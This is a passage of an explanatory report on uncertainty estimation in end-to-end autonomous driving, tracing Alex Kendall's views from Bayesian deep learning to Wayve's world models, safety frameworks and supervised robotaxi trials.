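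The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a use of uncertainty estimates closer to Kendall's, in which the car switches to cautious braking or simple lane-keeping when confidence is low. It also warns that these estimates can be poorly calibrated on unfamiliar inputs.

### Are there really two kinds?

Kendall's advice about when to use each kind of uncertainty assumes that a network can measure them separately. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) shows that "aleatoric" can refer to the noise in the training data, the noise in the test data, or the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited training. These can differ, and the usual formulas estimate only the last, sometimes badly when data are scarce.

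Critics single out Kendall and Gal's claim that epistemic uncertainty increases on unfamiliar inputs but aleatoric uncertainty does not. Kendall and Gal's own figures support this criticism. Aleatoric variance stayed flat in the depth test, but when they trained a network on CamVid's road scenes and tested it on indoor ones, its aleatoric measure more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264. The epistemic measure rose almost ninefold, so it was still the better signal of unfamiliar inputs. When a network modelled only one kind of uncertainty, either measure ranked pixels in much the same order. Kendall and Gal took this as a sign that each kind partly makes up for the absence of the other.

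Bickford Smith and colleagues instead propose defining uncertainty as the loss a system expects even after choosing its best action. Suppose that braking unnecessarily incurs a loss of 1 and hitting an obstacle a loss of 1,000. If the chance of an obstacle is 1%, the expected loss is 10 for driving on and 0.99 for braking, so the car should brake. At 50%, it should still brake, with an expected loss of 0.5. By the usual measures, the car is far more uncertain at 50% than at 1%, but by this measure it is less uncertain, because braking is more likely to be right. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) applies a similar idea to driving, treating an uncertainty as important if resolving it would change the car's plan.

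The distinction therefore matters less at the moment of braking. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), an introduction to the subject, likewise says that the source of uncertainty may not matter when a system is forced to decide. It matters more when engineers choose what data to collect. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that selecting training examples by a standard epistemic measure worked better than selecting them by total uncertainty, even though the epistemic measure was a worse estimate of how much uncertainty more data would remove.

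### Must the estimates be Bayesian?

These tests are better evidence that driving systems benefit from uncertainty estimates than that the estimates must be Bayesian. Ovadia and colleagues found that making only the last layer Bayesian gave worse calibration than rescaling a plain network's confidence. A more thorough Bayesian method did well on small images, but they had difficulty getting it to work on ImageNet. Deep ensembles, which their inventors had presented as a non-Bayesian alternative, performed best.

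Wilson replies that ensembles are not rivals to Bayesian methods, and Gustafsson and colleagues argue that ensembles are Bayesian in effect. Networks trained from different random starting points settle on different solutions, so together they roughly sample the range of weights that fit the data. Dropout explores that range less well. When Gustafsson and colleagues tested both on two toy problems, ensembles came closer than dropout to the results of a very slow method that researchers treat as the gold standard for Bayesian inference.

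The reply defends Kendall's title but weakens its claim, because if several ordinary networks trained separately count as Bayesian deep learning, an engineer can follow his advice without using any Bayesian theory. Some competing methods are also harder to classify as Bayesian. *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested a network that assigns belief to sets of classes as well as to single ones. On an autonomous racing task, it was more accurate and better calibrated than both a standard network and a Bayesian one. The researchers then used its uncertainty to control a vehicle's throttle, so that the vehicle slowed down for fallen cones and poor visibility. The test covered one task and one type of Bayesian network, but it is a direct counterexample to the idea that only Bayesian estimates are good enough to act on.

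Bayesian deep learning can also be defended on principle. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024), a doctoral thesis, starts from the view that Bayesian probability gives the rules for learning optimally from data. Its author concedes that Bayesian inference does not scale to large networks and datasets as ordinary training does, and tries to close the gap by building on existing deep learning methods. But "optimal" here means only best given the model's beliefs, as Bickford Smith and colleagues explain, and those beliefs may not match reality. A car that followed the rules perfectly from a bad starting assumption could still be confident that a trailer is sky, and only tests against real outcomes would reveal the error.

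## What Kendall has said about safety since founding Wayve

Kendall founded Wayve in 2017 with Amar Shah, another Cambridge machine learning researcher. Shah was its first chief executive and Kendall its first chief technology officer. The company set out to build end-to-end driving software, the approach Kendall had favoured in his talk that year. Since then, he has said less in public about measuring uncertainty and more about systems that learn enough to handle unfamiliar situations.

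### Uncertainty in Wayve's first months

At first the two founders presented end-to-end driving and uncertainty estimates together. Shah (2017) predicted in *Are we over-engineering autonomous vehicles?*, a machine learning workshop abstract, that self-driving would come from large amounts of data and end-to-end reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He called model uncertainty an overlooked component, as important as accuracy.

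In *Is recognition enough to learn how to see?*, the slides from a January talk under Wayve's name, Kendall (2018) listed "Safety & principled decision making" first among four uses of uncertainty. He repeated his advice that safety-critical applications need epistemic uncertainty and also recommended it for reinforcement learning. A system that learns by trial and error can use epistemic uncertainty to find the situations it has tried least. But his slide about Wayve did not mention uncertainty.

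### Learning to drive by trial and error

Six months later, Wayve had a car that learned to drive by reinforcement learning, without estimating epistemic uncertainty. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) taught a small electric car to stay in its lane on a 250-metre stretch of private road. A neural network received one camera image and the car's speed and steering angle. One part of the network chose the steering and speed, and another predicted how much reward would follow. The reward depended on how far the car travelled before the safety driver took over. Each run also ended if the car exceeded 10 km/h.

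| Method | Training runs | Training time | Takeovers in the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random actions | None | None | 34 |
| Driving straight at constant speed | None | None | 11 |
| Learning from camera images | 35 | 37 minutes | 1 |
| Learning from compressed images | 11 | 15 minutes | 0 |

The researchers added random noise to the car's actions to make it try new things. Kendall's January slides would have suggested steering it towards situations where epistemic uncertainty was high, but the researchers did not do this. Their image compression method came from Bayesian statistics, but they used it only to make the images easier to learn from. The safety driver decided when the car was in trouble, which was reasonable at 10 km/h on a private road.

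A year later, Wayve had moved to complex urban traffic and switched to training a network to imitate human drivers, according to *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), a thesis that used Wayve's approach. Kendall and colleagues had already pointed out the weakness of imitation, which is that nobody can collect expert examples of every situation a car may meet.

### The 2021 paper

Kendall returned to uncertainty in *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (Hawke, E and colleagues, 2021), which he wrote with three Wayve colleagues, including Vijay Badrinarayanan, his co-author on SegNet. They called the modular pipeline "AV1.0" and end-to-end driving "AV2.0". They considered modern perception "extremely good" and argued that the main gap was in decision-making. This was a change from 2017, when Kendall's main example was a car that had failed to recognise a trailer.

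They still saw a problem with the output of perception. If engineers decide in advance which categories exist, the software may misinterpret someone walking a bicycle, as the pedestrian in Tempe was. An end-to-end network does not have to assign that person to a single category before slowing down.

The paper lists seven "grand challenges" and says that learned driving requires solving all of them. The fourth is "Safety under uncertainty: know when and what we don't know". A learned driver should identify when its possible decisions are uncertain, then hand control to simpler, more robust systems that bring the car to a safe halt. The paper cites McAllister and colleagues' 2017 work on Bayesian deep learning and two other works here.

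So in 2021 Kendall still thought that safe driving needed uncertainty estimates, but he no longer specified that they should be Bayesian. The paper also says how the car should respond to a warning, which his blog post left out. Halting would probably have been right at Williston. In the fast lane of a motorway it could cause a crash, so the simpler system would still have to find a safe place to stop.

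Hawke and colleagues also argued that safety requirements do not rule out learned driving. They wanted engineers to assess the whole vehicle and use separate, interpretable methods to guard against specific failures of the network. The evidence would come from a large and changing body of data, as it does in medicine. They left open how to recheck a system quickly each time its network changes.

### Simulating what happens next

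A world model is a network that simulates how a scene may unfold. In Sequoia Capital's November 2025 interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Kendall said that Wayve first used one on the road in 2018. It had only 100,000 parameters and simulated a 30-by-3-pixel image of the road, but it helped train a driving system. Its successor, GAIA, generates detailed scenes from several cameras at once. According to *Wayve*, an unofficial set of notes on the research, GAIA can also generate different futures from the same opening scene.

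A world model can represent uncertainty by generating different futures. Suppose it generates 100 futures for an oncoming car at a junction, and the car turns across the road in 30 of them. A planner could treat this as a 30% chance of a turn and slow down, much as McAllister and colleagues proposed. This uncertainty is mostly aleatoric, because the image does not show what the other driver intends. If the scene contains something missing from the training data, all 100 futures could be wrong in the same way. An ensemble of world models might reveal this, but it would need more computation.

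Kendall presents world models mainly as a way to train a network to reason about what will happen. He credits them with two cautious behaviours. The car edges forward at a turn when something blocks its view, until it can see, and it slows down in fog. McAllister and colleagues had proposed something close to the first behaviour.

The behaviour alone does not show whether the network represents how much of the road is hidden or has learned that human drivers slow down in fog. Either would work in fog, but only the first would help much with a hazard that the human drivers in the training data never met.

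### Safety through generalisation

Kendall asked in Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* (2025), "The key question is how do you deal with things you haven't seen before?" He had asked much the same question in 2017 and answered that a model should report its uncertainty. Now he wanted a system general enough to understand unfamiliar situations, and he knew of no better technology for this than deep learning.

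This answer addresses a weakness in the earlier one. A car that can only detect that something is unfamiliar has to slow down, stop or call for help each time, even when the thing is harmless. During the drive before the Sequoia interview, Kendall's car met a worker unrolling something like a carpet beside a pedestrian crossing. The car had to predict whether the worker was about to step into the road, which it could not have done just by detecting that the scene was unfamiliar.

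Kendall's main evidence is the system's performance in new places. He told Sequoia Capital that Wayve had driven in more than 500 cities that year and that its measures of safety and comfort were almost the same in every country. Road signs and local rules were harder for the system to adapt to. After moving from Britain to the United States, it needed hundreds of hours of new data to get within 10% of its best performance. These are Wayve's own measures, and good average results in a new city do not show how a car handles the rarest hazards there.

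Wayve also searches its recordings for unusual events and situations where the system performs poorly, then trains more on those. This resembles active learning, another of the four uses of uncertainty on Kendall's 2018 slide, although he did not say Wayve uses uncertainty estimates to find these cases. GAIA supplies examples that are too rare or dangerous to record, such as near-collisions. Kendall says simulated data extend real data but cannot replace them, because the simulator learns from real driving.

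Kendall told Sequoia that Wayve "can't just pump more data in and hope that hallucinations go away". Hallucinations in language models are fluent but false statements, and the equivalent in a car might be braking for an obstacle that isn't there or failing to react to a real one. His alternative is an architecture that is still learned end to end but is "functionally safe" and can support a "behavioral safety case".

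In car engineering, functional safety means that a fault in the electronics should not put people in danger. For instance, a second computer might take over if the first fails. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A behavioural safety case would have to cover how the car drives when nothing is broken. The Williston crash shows why this matters as well, since NHTSA found no defect in a car that drove under a trailer.

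Kendall did not describe the architecture in the interview, but a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), gave some detail. Wayve's software produces a "safety map" of the traffic around the car and identifies safe paths through it. Badrinarayanan, now Wayve's vice president of AI, said that human drivers stay safe because they "adapt conservatively when they do not know what comes next". This is close to the 2017 argument, but a car can only follow that example if its software detects uncertainty about what comes next.

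Kendall also wants more sensors for cars that let the driver stop watching the road. Radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, would provide redundancy and help with cases that cameras cannot handle.

Kendall is sceptical of adding hand-written rules to a learned system, and told Sequoia that such hybrids can combine "the worst of both worlds". This seems to conflict with the simpler backup systems in the 2021 paper. The two are compatible if the backup only stops the car and does not share the driving, but he has not said whether Wayve still plans to use it that way.

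### Explaining decisions in words

Wayve has kept working on interpretability, one of the three themes of McAllister and colleagues' paper. In September 2023 it released Lingo-1, a model that answers questions about the car's driving. Kendall told Fortune (2023) that language was a powerful way to make a driving AI safe and understandable. He later suggested to Sequoia that engineers or regulators could ask such a system why a car had acted as it did.

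An explanation in words is harder to test than an uncertainty estimate, because engineers can measure how well the estimate is calibrated. If the system's explanation is that it slowed down for a cyclist, they have to find out whether the cyclist caused the braking, for example by rerunning a simulation without the cyclist.

### A change of emphasis

In the Sequoia interview and another long one from 2025, Episode 6 of Arm's *Tech Unheard*, Kendall does not mention Bayesian deep learning. He told Arm's chief executive that driving was a decision-making problem "dealing with uncertainty", but did not propose measuring that uncertainty. The clearest change is therefore in what he emphasizes. He may also have stopped believing that safe AI needs Bayesian deep learning, as his 2017 title claimed. This is an inference from his silence, based on the fact that a discussion of hallucinations would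 have been a natural place to bring up Bayesian methods if he still thought them essential.

Kendall has not explained the shift, but several reasons are plausible. He told Arm that computing power in the car was a limiting factor, and repeated runs or ensembles would use more of it. Wayve had also gathered more than 100 petabytes of data, and in 2017 he and Gal had written that large datasets remove most epistemic uncertainty. He also now has a product to sell to carmakers, who may care more about what it can handle than about how it reports its limits.

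None of this shows that Wayve's software lacks uncertainty estimates. Hawke and colleagues themselves called the industry "tight-lipped", and a company may use methods in its cars that it doesn't mention in interviews.

End-to-end driving systems can also provide such estimates. Hoffmann and Klein (2021), in *Marginally Calibrated Response Distributions for End-to-End Learning in Autonomous Driving*, argued that these systems must do so to meet safety requirements. They said that most gave only a single answer because estimating a full range of answers took more training time or computation. They demonstrated a faster method on highway driving data.

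*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes another method, in which a network generates many possible paths, each made of eight points a quarter of a second apart. The software calculates the car's speed along each path and uses the variance of those speeds as its main measure of uncertainty. The variance is high if, for example, the car almost stops in half the paths and drives on in the other half.

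### What outsiders can check

Wayve has helped to publish a method for examining the data behind a driving system. The University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) describes this method, OASISS, which Warwick and Wayve developed together. Assessors first check whether the training and test data cover the system's operating limits and the other conditions it is likely to meet. A car designed to avoid snow but intended for London should still have snowy scenes in its data, because it sometimes snows there. Assessors then check whether the data reflect how often each condition occurs. If there are gaps, the developer can argue that the system is safe despite them. Innovate UK Business Connect says the wider project's methods also apply to fully end-to-end systems.

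OASISS could find some unfamiliar inputs before a car encounters them, which is better than an alarm on the road. But assessors can only look for conditions that someone has thought to list. Kendall objects to hand-written rules because nobody can list every situation in advance, and that objection applies here too. Good data coverage also does not prove that the network learned the right thing.

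Others in the industry still have doubts. The technology chief of Nissan, a Wayve customer, told Reuters that the system was the "most advanced" but that it was difficult to see how it makes decisions. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, combines end-to-end AI with rules and maps, and said that end-to-end models alone "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale". After a ride in a Wayve car, an engineer with two decades in the field wrote in Driving Vision News (2026) that "end-to-end" slogans tend to raise as many questions as they answer.

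Kendall has two replies. He told Sequoia that engineers now have good tools for understanding learned systems, and that it is naive to expect to trace a complex machine's decision to a single line of code. The second point is fair, and it applies to Waymo's networks too. But it makes evidence from driving more important, because people who cannot inspect a system's reasoning have to judge it by how it drives.

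Waymo has more of that evidence. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports well over 100 million driverless miles and less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. Wayve cannot produce a comparable record while its cars have safety drivers, who may prevent the crashes that researchers would need to count.

Human drivers in America have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a system is no worse, its cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Fifteen cars driving 200 miles a day each would need more than 270 years. This is why Kendall puts so much weight on simulation, although less serious crashes are more common and give useful evidence sooner. The time required also makes it hard to recheck a changed system, and Wayve updates its main models every month or so.

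Kendall told Arm that proving safety was one of the harder challenges in self-driving. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters that Wayve's method for handling unusual situations was one of several that might work. He expected safe driverless deployment across the United States to take at least a decade. Siddartha Khastgir, the Warwick professor who presented OASISS to a United Nations working party, thought end-to-end systems should be quicker to develop but would not call either approach safer.

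### Regulation and deployment

Kendall is more comfortable with rules for particular uses of AI than with rules for AI in general. He told Arm that general-purpose AI was hard to regulate, whereas regulators of driving or medicine already understand the risks. He said Wayve had helped the British government with the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 and was working on international rules. He thought the main obstacle to wide use was still the technology.

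On 3 September 2026, Uber and Wayve began carrying passengers in London. The Associated Press called this the city's first self-driving taxi service in *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026), but every car has a human driver ready to intervene. Wayve (2026) calls the rides "supervised" and offers them anywhere in London except the airports. According to Nordqvist's *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (2026), the trial will last one year and use up to 15 cars.

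The licence the companies chose legally requires a human driver. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that London's transport authority licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, which makes the driver responsible throughout the journey. Since May 2026 a separate permit has allowed trials without a driver, but by early September no operator had completed even its first stage in London. The choice of licence is therefore little evidence of whether Wayve's software could drive safely alone.

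Later that month, Wayve agreed to supply Mercedes-Benz with driver assistance for city streets and motorways, to appear in cars within two years. Popa (2026) notes in *Mercedes-Benz is putting a British AI driver into its production cars* that drivers will have to keep watching the road. Mercedes already sells another system that lets them look away, but only at up to 95 km/h in the right-hand lane of a motorway, behind another vehicle and above 4°C. Kendall wants to go much further. In Gradient Dissent's *Uber, Nissan, and Mercedes Chose This Self-Driving Startup* (2026), he said he expects the industry to reach a point where "every vehicle is capable of driverless operation."
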